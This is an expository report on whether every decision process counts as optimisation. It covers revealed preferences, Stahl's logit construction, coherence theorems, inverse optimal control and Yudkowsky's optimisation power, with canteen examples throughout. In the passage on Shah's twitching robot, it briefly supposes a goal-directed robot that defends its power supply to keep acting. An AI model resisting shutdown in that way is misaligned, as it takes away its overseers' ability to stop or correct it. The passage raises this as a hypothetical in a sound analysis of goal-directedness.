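# Whether every decision process is a kind of optimisation, and what refusing to optimise would involve

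## What does the claim that every decision process is optimisation say?

Optimisation means finding the best option in a set by some measure, as when engineers shape a wing to reduce drag. In the theory of rationality, which studies how people and other agents ought to reason and choose, some writers use the word far more widely. They hold that any way of making decisions is a kind of optimisation, because it pushes the world towards some states rather than others. On this view, a person who orders the same lunch every day without thinking is optimising, just as a careful planner is. These writers add that someone who truly refused to optimise would have to stop responding to feedback about how past actions turned out.

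If this view is correct in a substantial sense, nobody can follow the advice to optimise less or design an agent that does not optimise. If it is correct only because its defenders have stretched the word "optimisation" to cover everything, the advice may still be sound, but we still need to work out which kind of optimisation the advice applies to.

### Basic definitions

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, give a definition that they intend to cover all of mathematical optimisation. It needs a set of options, M, and an objective function, f, which is a rule that gives each option a number. To optimise is then to choose an option x from M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every option m in M. (Strictly, they require a ranking without ties. With ordinary numbers two options can share the top score, and then either will do.)

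Suppose a canteen offers soup at £4 with 8 grams of protein, a sandwich at £6 with 20 grams, and a curry at £9 with 30 grams. If the objective function is the price, and the diner wants it as small as possible, the best option is the soup. If the diner instead wants as much protein as possible, the best option is the curry. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025), a paper on the side effects of optimising social systems, also includes constraints, which rule out some options before any are compared. A diner who wants the cheapest lunch with at least 15 grams of protein has to rule out the soup, which leaves the sandwich as the best option. The question "which lunch is best?" therefore has no answer until someone supplies an objective function and the constraints.

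The mathematical definition is ambiguous because the inequality f(x) ≥ f(m) describes a result, while the words "to choose" describe what happened beforehand. If a diner throws a die and happens to get the soup, which is the cheapest dish, the inequality holds even though the diner never compared prices. This report therefore uses two terms. Optimisation in the narrow sense is searching among options, scoring them by an objective function and taking the best one found. Optimisation in the broad sense is making some states of the world more likely than they would otherwise be, by whatever means.

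A decision process is any procedure that takes in a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. It needs no goals or scores, so a habit is a decision process, and so is rolling a die with a dish assigned to each face. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. "Soup on cold days, a sandwich on warm days" is a policy for someone who faces only those two kinds of day. With three dishes to choose from, there are 3 × 3 = 9 such policies.

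Different decision processes can produce the same policy. One diner might follow a card that lists soup for cold days and a sandwich for warm days. Another might work out each morning which dish would be most pleasant at that temperature, and choose the same dishes. Someone who only watched them eat could not tell which process each diner used.

### The argument

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs as follows:

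1. Every decision process makes some outcomes likelier than they would otherwise be.
2. To make some outcomes likelier is to steer the world towards them.
3. To steer the world is to optimise.
4. So every decision process optimises.

The steps do lead to the conclusion, provided that the words keep the same meaning throughout. Whether they do is less clear.

Step 1 depends on what "otherwise" means. If the comparison is a lunch picked at random, each dish has a probability of 1/3. A diner who always orders soup raises the probability of soup from 1/3 to 1, which is plainly a push. A diner who throws a fair die leaves every probability at 1/3 and so pushes nothing, even though throwing a die is a decision process. A defender of the argument can reply that the right comparison is with a world in which the diner never came to lunch, and then even the die raises the chance of each dish being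 eaten from 0 to 1/3. That makes step 1 true, but only because the comparison was chosen to suit it. *Selection vs Control*, an essay by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, points out more generally that it is unclear what the "un-optimised" baseline should be for anything that acts in the world and gets only one path through it.

The word "steer" in step 2 usually suggests a destination. Someone who forgets to turn off a tap makes a flood more likely, but few people would say that they steered the house towards a flood. If "steer" covers the forgotten tap, step 2 is true but step 3 becomes much harder to accept. Requiring a destination makes step 3 more plausible, but then step 2 is false.

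The argument depends mostly on step 3. If "optimise" is meant in the broad sense, step 3 is true by definition, but the conclusion only restates step 1. If it is meant in the narrow sense, step 3 needs a separate argument, because a process can make an outcome more likely without searching for anything.

The corollary about feedback is that an agent that did not optimise could not respond to what had happened to it. Suppose that the soup makes a diner ill on Monday, so she orders the sandwich on Tuesday. Her response has changed which outcomes are likely, so by steps 2 and 3 she has optimised. To avoid optimising, she would have to order on Tuesday as if the soup had not made her ill.

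This is hard to reconcile with step 4. If every decision process optimises, then a diner who orders soup regardless of how ill it makes her is still optimising, even though she ignores feedback. The corollary is then only vacuously true, because there are no non-optimising agents for it to describe. Ignoring feedback lets an agent avoid optimising only if optimisation requires feedback. But on that definition the diner's decision process does not optimise, which contradicts step 4. So a defender can claim that optimisation is unavoidable, or that agents can avoid it by ignoring feedback, but the two claims need different definitions of optimisation.

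### Three readings of "is optimisation"

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that "this decision process is optimisation" can mean at least three things.

On the descriptive reading, the claim means that some objective function gives the agent's behaviour the highest score. Nothing inside the agent needs to correspond to this function, and an observer can write it down afterwards.

On the steering reading, the claim means that every decision process pushes the world towards some state. This is optimisation in the broad sense, and several people who write about the theory of agents start from something like it. *Optimization*, a wiki entry, summarises optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and adds that researchers have not agreed on a formal or intuitive definition. *The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, has a stricter version,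 in which a system optimises if it tends as a whole to evolve towards a predictable target configuration, whether or not it contains a mind or an engine that does the optimising. This is more demanding than step 1, because a process can make an outcome slightly more likely even if the whole system does not tend towards any target.

On the search reading, the claim means that every decision process looks through options for the one that scores best, which is optimisation in the narrow sense. *Selection vs Control* quotes such a definition from machine learning researchers who wanted to know when a trained system has itself become an optimiser. By their definition, the system must search internally through possible outputs or plans, using an objective function that it explicitly represents. They state that a system is not an optimiser just because its behaviour maximises some objective, so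 they reject the descriptive reading.

Four people in the canteen show how the three readings differ. Ana reads the three prices, compares them and orders the soup because it is cheapest. All three readings fit her. Ben orders soup every day and has not looked at the menu for years. An observer can describe him as maximising cheapness, or as maximising soup, and his habit makes soup the more likely outcome, but he does not search.

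Chloe compares the dishes carefully and orders the curry for its protein, but the kitchen has only soup left and serves it to everyone. The search reading fits her because she looked for the best option and found it, but the steering reading fails because her choice made no difference to what she ate. Dev chooses by throwing a fair die. He does not search, and he does not push the outcome in any direction compared with a random lunch. The descriptive reading still fits him, because an observer can give all three dishes the same score and say that whatever Dev eats is the best available. Since the descriptive reading fits even Dev, we should doubt that it tells us much.

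Ben is probably the most common of the four. In *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, Petter Holme (2025) endorses the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that people do many things out of habit, tradition, custom or duty. He gives the example of agreeing to mentor a young academic at another university. He imagines someone asking whether he did it for future favours, his CV or his reputation, and he answers no each time. He says he was acting as the sort of person he is, and he was not too busy when asked. The imagined questioner then suggests that he was following a norm that has evolved to help people balance their commitments.

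Holme objects that the questioner has changed the subject from a decision that took seconds to a cultural process that took years. The new explanation is also vaguer, and many others would fit equally well. In the terms used here, the questioner failed to find a search and looked for something else to call optimisation. Holme does not deny that some explanations of this kind are right, but he asks anyone who offers one to show that optimisation is happening, rather than assume it and fit the facts to the assumption.

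Holme has a good example of why fitting the facts is not enough. The frequencies of words in a text follow a regular mathematical pattern, with a few common words and a great many rare ones. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf attributed this pattern to people making their language efficient, and Benoit Mandelbrot turned that idea into equations. Herbert Simon then produced similar distributions from a model of constrained random growth in which nobody has any purpose. A pattern that looks like the product of optimisation can therefore come from a process without any, though Holme thinks optimisation and random growth are probably both at work in language.

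### The 2020 discussion

The broad claim was discussed in August 2020 on LessWrong, a forum devoted largely to rationality. Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, started the exchange by linking to a post by the blogger nostalgebraist about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The blogger noticed that explaining why this is bad requires saying "the results are worse", which requires a standard for judging results, and any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own. Showing that a cautious rule of thumb earns more money than an attempt to calculate the best possible plan concedes that there is some function whose highest point is the true target, so it seems hard even to criticise optimisation without assuming an objective function.

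A commenter called Dagon defended two versions of the claim that decisions are optimisation. The first was the descriptive reading. When David Manheim objected that people's goals are not even coherent, Dagon replied that any given decision could still be an optimisation of something, but admitted doubting whether this was a useful model. Manheim answered with the standard objection to this reading, that it predicts nothing. Elsewhere in the discussion Dagon went further and defended the search reading, granting that humans are not consistent maximisers over time but adding that "each instantaneous decision is an optimization calculation within the brain". This is a claim about what brains do, so it would need evidence about brains, which Dagon did not offer.

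Dagon was responding there to Demski, who had written that many broadly intelligent processes are not best understood as optimising some function. When asked for examples, Demski gave several, mostly about reasoning and learning, and concluded that calling something optimisation often explains very little about it. This objection differs slightly from saying that the description is false. Demski accepted that standard decision theories end by picking the action with the highest score, but doubted that this step was enough to make the whole procedure optimisation.

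Gordon Seidoh Worley then defended the steering reading. Worley preferred to use "optimization" for making the world more likely to be one way than another, because he thought this was the more natural category for what most people mean. Demski replied that almost anything does that. Worley then proposed a more precise definition, that there is optimisation wherever there is a feedback loop. Demski thought this was an improvement but gave cases it seemed to misclassify, including optimisation without any feedback loop. Worley was content to count all of them as optimisation and returned to his original wording, which he thought came closer to capturing everything, though it was not formal.

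Worley kept the claim broad and accepted the consequences, but Dagon, faced with the same examples from Demski, narrowed it. Dagon had meant only that decisions are optimisation processes, not that everything is, and now thought even the claim about decisions too strong. Dagon still suspected that "intentionality is an optimization process", and although Dagon did not define intentionality, the word most naturally means acting on purpose here. On that reading, the claim no longer covers Dev's die, and it probably does not cover Ben's unthinking soup either. The revised claim may well be true, but it covers only some decision processes, so it cannot support a conclusion about all of them.

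Demski replied that people on LessWrong often assume, usually implicitly, that everything is optimisation, and suggested breaking the concept into more careful ones. Demski proposed starting with the distinction that *Selection vs Control* draws between a process that can try many options and keep the best, and one that has to act in the world as it goes along and gets a single attempt.

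## Can every pattern of behaviour be described as maximising something?

Every pattern of behaviour can be described as maximising something, provided that nothing limits what the "something" can be. For any policy, we can write an objective function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Ben orders soup every day from a menu of three dishes, so his function assigns 1 to soup and 0 to the other two. Over five days Ben scores 5, while a diner who orders soup on four days and a sandwich on the fifth scores 4. Nobody can score more than 5, so Ben's habit maximises the function.

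More complicated behaviour can be described in the same way, using a function with more inputs. Suppose a diner orders curry after any two days of soup, except in April. A function of today's dish alone could not reward this pattern, but one that also takes in the date and the whole history of lunches can give 1 to the dish the pattern requires and 0 to the rest.

The construction works less well when behaviour is random. Giving all three dishes the same score is consistent with Dev choosing by rolling a die, but it is equally consistent with him choosing soup every day, so it does not explain why he chooses each dish about a third of the time.

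### Stahl's proof for random behaviour

The economist Dale Stahl (2014), in *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, found a construction that reproduces the probabilities as well. He was answering the economists Ronald Harstad and Reinhard Selten, who had separated "boundedly rational" behaviour (roughly, that of people with limited powers of reasoning) from behaviour based on optimisation. Stahl thought this distinction made no difference. He defined a situation as the actions open to someone plus any other information they have, and a behavioural rule as anything that gives each action a probability in each situation.

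His proof uses the logit formula, a standard model of imperfect choice. Each option has a utility, which is the economist's name for the score that an objective function gives it. Random noise shifts each utility up or down at the moment of choice, and the person takes whichever option then comes out highest. If the noise follows what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing option a is

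P(a) = e^u(a) ÷ (the sum of e^u over all the options)

where u is the utility and e is about 2.718. Options with higher utility are more likely to win but are not certain to.

Economists usually start with utilities and work out the probabilities from them. Stahl instead starts with the probabilities, and sets the utility of each action equal to the natural logarithm of the probability with which the person already chooses it. Suppose a diner called Eva orders soup with probability 0.7, the sandwich with 0.2 and the curry with 0.1.

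| Dish | Probability | Utility (logarithm of the probability) | e^utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.7 | −0.357 | 0.7 |
| Sandwich | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.2 |
| Curry | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 1, so dividing by the total changes nothing and the formula returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The same method works for any other probabilities, because the exponential cancels the logarithm. The utilities are not unique. If we double each one and add 5, we get 4.287, 1.781 and 0.395, which produce the same behaviour when the noise is twice as large.

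The method also assigns utilities to Dev and Ben, though the results are odd. All three of Dev's utilities are −1.10, so the noise alone determines his choices. Ben's utility for soup is 0, and his utility for each other dish is the logarithm of 0, which Stahl sets at minus infinity by convention. If these utilities measured what Ben wants, he would find a sandwich infinitely bad, but we know only that he always orders soup.

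Stahl's utilities also depend on the situation. Suppose the kitchen runs out of curry and Eva then orders soup and the sandwich equally often. His method gives both dishes a new utility of −0.693 and again fits her choices perfectly. If each dish had a fixed utility, she would still have ordered soup and the sandwich in a ratio of 7 to 2, and the probability of soup would have risen to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Her choices therefore refute the theory that her utilities are fixed, but no choices could refute a theory that lets the observer assign new utilities for every menu.

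Stahl did not think his proof showed that people are optimisers. He wrote that a mathematical equivalence between two descriptions is no reason to favour one of them, and an observer can describe a noisy maximiser as a rule follower just as well as the reverse. He granted that utilities are easier to estimate from data, because a utility can be any number while probabilities have to add up to 1, but he did not think this convenience showed which description was right. He saw some advantages in talking about rules, because a rule fits easily into a theory of how behaviour evolves, while the optimising interpretation needs extra assumptions about the decision maker and how they decide.

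He also warned against using these utilities to judge whether someone is better off. They only restate how often Eva orders each dish, so they cannot show that soup is good for her. To evaluate a policy, economists could instead estimate how people would vote on it. A person's willingness to pay for the policy would then be the tax at which they are equally likely to vote for or against it.

### What a function written afterwards can predict

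Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the example of a robot that only twitches to show how little follows from the trivial construction. He was responding to the argument that very capable AI systems would maximise expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and would therefore be dangerous. The robot perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the twitches it actually makes and 0 to anything else, but it isn't pursuing a goal and isn't dangerous.

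Shah's robot is different from one that tries to twitch as much as possible, though the two might look identical until someone reaches for the plug. The second robot might defend its power supply, because it cannot twitch without power. Shah's robot would not, and if it broke down it would simply stop. The trivial function does not help us predict what happens next, because an observer can only fill in "whatever the robot does" after the robot has done it.

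In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic and adds that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function of this kind. Such a function is a bad theory of the robot for the same reason that "a witch did it" is a bad theory of anything. But Fernandez thinks Shah missed a connection between maximising and having goals, and proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict what it will do.

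"Best" here can mean quickest or shortest. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually far easier to ask which move would help it win. To illustrate the second meaning, we could write two programs to predict the twitching robot. One would print "twitch" over and over. The other would model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement with the highest utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed.

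This test separates Ana from Ben. Ana always orders the cheapest dish, which has been the soup at £4. If the soup goes up to £7, the rule "Ana minimises the price" predicts that she will switch to the £6 sandwich. Ben will go on ordering soup, and "Ben orders soup" is the shortest and most accurate description of him. We can describe both as maximisers, but only Ana's objective function gives us information beyond a list of past lunches.

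Fernandez concedes that the test depends partly on who is doing the predicting. Shah objected that many people have no better model of their laptop than as something pursuing a goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The version about program length is less subjective, since changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. Another commenter worried that the test would have little practical use, because we would have to work out how a system behaves to find out whether it behaves like a maximiser, and by then we could answer our questions about it directly. That is a fair objection to using the test to judge whether an AI system is safe, but it does not affect the distinction between Ana and Ben.

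The researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that random behaviour is especially hard to fit in this way. If some of an agent's actions are random, one of them will eventually contradict any simple utility function we propose, and we will need a more complicated one. Specifying which of three dishes Dev ate takes about 1.58 bits of information, so a function that picks out his actual lunches needs about 158 bits for 100 lunches and 1,585 bits for 1,000, while the description "Dev throws a die" stays the same length.

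We could shorten the function by making it depend on how Dev chose, so that it gives 1 to any lunch picked by a throw of the die. Ngo replied to a similar suggestion that we would then need a special label for every possible way of making decisions, and might as well study those ways directly. Stahl's method avoids the growing function because it is only meant to reproduce the probabilities. But for Dev it does this by making all the utilities equal and attributing every choice to noise, so the maximising part of the description explains nothing.

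### The argument from coherence

So far we have started with behaviour and looked for a function to fit it. Coherence arguments instead start from the premise that an agent should not let others exploit it. Their conclusion is that the agent must have preferences that a utility function can represent.

Suppose a diner prefers soup to the sandwich, the sandwich to the curry, and the curry to soup, and will pay 10p to swap any dish for one she prefers. She starts with soup. A trader swaps her soup for the curry, the curry for the sandwich, and the sandwich for soup, charging her 10p each time. She now has the soup she started with and is 30p poorer. The trader can repeat this until her money runs out.

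No utility function can represent her preferences, because soup would need a higher number than the sandwich, the sandwich a higher number than the curry, and the curry a higher number than soup. If she reversed any one of these preferences, a utility function could represent them. For example, if she preferred soup to the curry, we could give soup 3, the sandwich 2 and the curry 1.

Many choices also involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s about preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

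- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third lottery to the same gamble with B in place of A.

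For any such agent, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a diner likes curry best, a sandwich second and soup least. We can assign curry a utility of 1 and soup a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain sandwich and a 60% chance of curry with a 40% chance of soup, the sandwich has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss between curry and soup has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should prefer the sandwich.

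The story about the trader supports transitivity, but it gives much less support to completeness. A diner who cannot compare soup with a sandwich never swaps one for the other. If he has soup, he refuses to swap it for the sandwich even when the trader adds 10p, although he prefers a sandwich and 10p to a sandwich alone. If he were merely indifferent between the two dishes, he would accept the swap once the 10p was added. A utility function would have to give soup the same number as the sandwich and also the same number as the sandwich with 10p, which is impossible because he prefers the sandwich with 10p. Still, no trader can make him lose money through a cycle of swaps, because he accepts only those that clearly improve his lunch. An agent that cannot be exploited is therefore guaranteed to have a utility function only if it can already compare all its options.

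The trader also needs a customer who does not foresee the later offers. A diner who knew about all three in advance could refuse the first and keep her 30p, without changing her preferences between the dishes.

The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent values or what counts as an outcome. In the story, the outcomes were dishes and money. But the outcomes could be whole histories, and then the diner may simply have wanted to spend 30p on trading her lunch three times. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others, as in the trivial construction.

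It is sometimes reasonable to count histories as outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. They end up back where they started, with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but she thinks people have concluded too much from this. It means only that coherence never makes any behaviour impossible. Coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others, which is what matters for predicting what agents will do.

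She also argues that an agent can look coherent to an observer without being coherent inside. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could still describe the assistant as coherent by saying that it just likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change, because it is wasting money by its own standards.

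Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

She guesses that agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because they stop undoing their own work. She does not claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She also accepts that the arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences. If she is right, we can use coherence to predict something about how agents with preferences are likely to change. But those changes depend on what is going on inside the agents, which an observer cannot establish by finding a function that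 fits their behaviour.

### What happens when we restrict the objective

The claim that something maximises an objective becomes informative once we limit which objectives are allowed. According to Fermat's principle in physics, for example, light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. (Strictly, it is a path whose travel time barely changes if we alter the path slightly.) Travel time is chosen as the quantity before anyone observes a ray of light, so the principle predicts how far light will bend when it enters water, and it would be false if light bent by a different amount. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* contrasts principles like this, which follow from established theories, with others that hold only in special cases. When the facts contradict those other principles, their supporters fall back on saying that the principles give a "general direction".

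Economists have a similar test for choices. They infer people's preferences from what they choose, and call these revealed preferences. Suppose we offer a diner each possible pair from three dishes, and assume she strictly prefers whatever she picks. She makes three choices between two dishes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Three dishes have only 6 possible rankings, and each ranking produces a different pattern. The other 2 patterns fit no ranking because they go in a circle, such as soup over the sandwich, the sandwich over the curry, and the curry over the soup.

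The test gets harder to pass as the number of dishes grows. With five dishes there are 1,024 patterns, of which 120 fit a ranking. With ten there are about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800 fit a ranking. Someone choosing at random among ten dishes would have about one chance in ten million of passing, so a pass is evidence that the diner is not choosing at random.

The test becomes trivial again if we allow ties or describe the options more finely. With ties, a diner who is indifferent between all the dishes can choose any of them without contradicting her ranking. With finer descriptions, "soup when the alternative was the sandwich" is a different option from "soup when the alternative was the curry", so no option appears in two pairs and no circle can form. Finer descriptions are sometimes justified, as when a polite diner takes the curry unless it is the last portion, but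 we need a reason for them besides making the choices fit the theory.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems in a desired state, gives a more precise example. Let x be how far a system has strayed from where it should be, and let u be the correction that a controller applies. Suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x + u

Without correction, a small error grows exponentially, as when a broom balanced on a hand starts to tip. If the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so that u = −kx for some fixed number k, the error's rate of change becomes (1 − k)x, and the error shrinks towards zero whenever k is greater than 1. With k = 1.5, for example, an error of 10 falls to about 3.7 after two units of time and to less than 0.1 after ten.

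Engineers normally choose a cost and look for the controller that minimises it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman set out the inverse problem of finding every cost for which a given controller is optimal. Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic explain in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) that some controllers stabilise a system without minimising any meaningful cost.

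In our example, a natural cost is qx² + u², added up over all future time. The first term penalises error and the second penalises effort, and q is a number that sets how much error matters compared with effort. It cannot be negative, or the controller would earn a reward for letting the system stray. To find the best controller, we can use the fact that kx² changes at the rate 2kx(x + u). A little algebra then gives

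k(k − 2)x² + u² = (u + kx)² − (the rate of change of kx²)

If we set q = k(k − 2), the left side is our cost. For any controller that brings x to zero from a starting error of x₀, the cost over time adds up to kx₀² plus the total of (u + kx)². The first part is the same for every such controller. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if u = −kx throughout. So the rule u = −kx minimises the cost with q = k(k − 2), and q is not negative only if k is at least 2.

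| k | Total squared error, starting from x = 1 | Total squared effort | q = k(k − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 2.667 | 8 |

The table shows what is wrong with k = 1.5. Switching to k = 2 reduces both the error and the effort, so k = 1.5 cannot be the best choice however we weigh one against the other. Pushing too gently is wasteful because the error lasts longer and the controller has to go on correcting it. (The case k = 2 is slightly special. With q = 0 only effort counts, and the cheapest thing to do is nothing, so k = 2 is the best choice only among controllers that bring x to zero.)

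Kalman proved a more general result for linear systems with a single control and costs made of squares and products. A stable controller is optimal if and only if its return difference is at least 1 in size at every frequency. The return difference measures how well feedback protects a system against variations in its components. In our example, this again requires k to be at least 2. With k = 1.5, the return difference falls to 0.5 for slow variations, so the feedback doubles their effect. Whether a controller minimises a cost of this kind therefore affects how well it tolerates faults. If a fault weakens the controller by 40%, k = 2 falls to 1.2 and still works, but k = 1.5 falls to 0.9 and the error grows without limit.

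We can still find a cost that k = 1.5 minimises if we drop the restriction. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so it penalises only departures from what the controller already does. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that in any linear control system where the correction depends only on the current state, the controller is optimal for some cost made of squares and products, as long as the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the control. In the expansion of (u + 1.5x)², that term is 3xu.

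As with the twitching robot, minimising a cost of this kind is no evidence that the controller is any good. With k = 0.5 the error grows for ever, but the controller still minimises (u + 0.5x)², with a total cost of zero.

Engineers often look for a cost function after they have built the controller. Karafyllis and colleagues explain that finding the best controller for a given cost is practically impossible for most nonlinear systems with more than a few variables, so it is easier to build one that works and then show that it minimises something. But they insist that the cost be meaningful. For a linear system, this means separate quadratic penalties on the state and the control, each of which must grow with what it penalises, and this requirement rules out (u + 0.5x)².

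Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, reverse part of the usual order. The engineer first chooses how to penalise effort, and a formula turns an existing controller into one that is optimal for that penalty. If the penalty is the square of the effort, the formula doubles the original controller. In our example this turns k = 1.5 into k = 3, which is optimal with q = 3, and doubling any other k above 1 also gives a number above 2. They call their method "half-direct-optimal" because the construction still determines the penalty on error, so the engineer can't choose it.

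## When does pushing the world towards a state count as optimisation?

On the steering reading, a decision process optimises because it pushes the world towards some state. But almost everything changes the world slightly, so this reading needs a standard for which pushes count. One proposal is to measure how unlikely the result would have been by chance. Another is to check whether a system still ends up in the same state after a disturbance.

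### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, measures how small a target a process has hit. He ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, counts those at least as good as the one that happened, and divides that number by the total. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the inverse of this share.

Suppose the canteen opens a salad bar with ten ingredients, and a diner can take or leave each one. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible salads, which we can treat as equally likely. The diner ranks them all before she starts.

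| Rank of the salad she gets | Share of salads at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2nd | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| 64th | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th | 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the share of possible salads that are at least as good as the one chosen. A salad picked at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, because some random picks are good, so a single score of one or two bits is very weak evidence of optimisation.

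Counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which restates Yudkowsky's proposal more formally, uses a default probability distribution instead. The distribution represents our beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose the kitchen picks a dish for anyone who forgets to order, and picks soup half the time. A diner who likes soup best and orders it scores 1 bit. If the kitchen picked soup only once in 32 lunches, the same order would score 5 bits.

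The score therefore depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that choosing the right default is most of the problem. The reader also imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that makes the world as good as it can be and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits. Optimisation power measures how unlikely a result is, which can differ greatly from how much skill or effort it took.

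The ranking matters even more than the default. Suppose a diner tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of the ten ingredients, and we then declare the resulting salad the best. Her coin tosses score 10 bits, and so would any other procedure if we ranked its result best afterwards. For the score to mean anything, we have to fix the ranking before we see the result, or at least have independent evidence for it.

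Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, asking how we would know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. His answer is similar to Fernandez's test based on program length. A hypothesis about what a mind wants has to save more bits than are needed to state it. It takes 10 bits to specify one salad out of 1,024, so a ranking made up to fit that salad takes as many bits to state as it saves. If the diner then had the same salad on each of the next four days, the ranking would save us 40 bits.

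But as with Ben's soup, "the same salad every day" would save just as much. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimisation becomes useful when we can disturb a system so that its next steps are hard to predict but its final result is not. When a chess champion plays a beginner, for example, we can predict the winner much more easily than the champion's moves.

A high score is also not always evidence of an optimiser. That depends on how likely the result would be with an optimiser as well as without one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined knowing that any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of exactly 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by luck.

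### The view that everything optimises a little

Some people conclude that everything optimises to some degree, with a pebble optimising very little, an animal more, and a human more still. They measure how strongly something optimises for a goal by comparing how likely the goal is to be achieved with that thing present and with it absent. The difference will almost never be exactly zero, and if it is negative, the thing optimises for the opposite goal. Something that did not optimise at all would have to score zero for every possible goal.

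One objection is that success at many goals is measured in whole numbers. If the goal is for a candidate to win as many electoral votes as possible, most pebbles make no difference to the result. A defender can reply that a pebble might still slightly change the expected number of votes. That may be true, but a bigger problem is that the view lets us go through every possible goal until we find one that the pebble affects, which is another way of choosing the ranking afterwards. Saying that the pebble optimises for something then means only that it has effects.

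Comparing the world with and without a system can also mislead us when we fix the goal in advance. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has criticised definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap passes this test for the goal of keeping water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. But Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, designed by someone who had that goal.

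He admitted that the cap was not a very strong counterexample to Yudkowsky's account, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than one involving goals. His other example was his liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would die and stop earning money, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything it could do to make him much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

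One suggested repair was to call the cap and the liver "downstream" of an optimiser, meaning that another process with a relevant goal produced them. Filan replied that the proposed test for being downstream was still too broad. It would count the Earth's crust as downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

These examples pass the test without being optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes an optimiser that fails it. He borrows the example's structure from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about moral responsibility. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, without knowing that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she could not have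 done otherwise.

In Filan's example, a good player of the board game Go thinks carefully about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. If the player has a 70% chance of winning and Shin would have 99%, removing the player would raise his side's chances by 29 percentage points. The test therefore implies that he is working against his own side, even though he is trying to win and is good at it.

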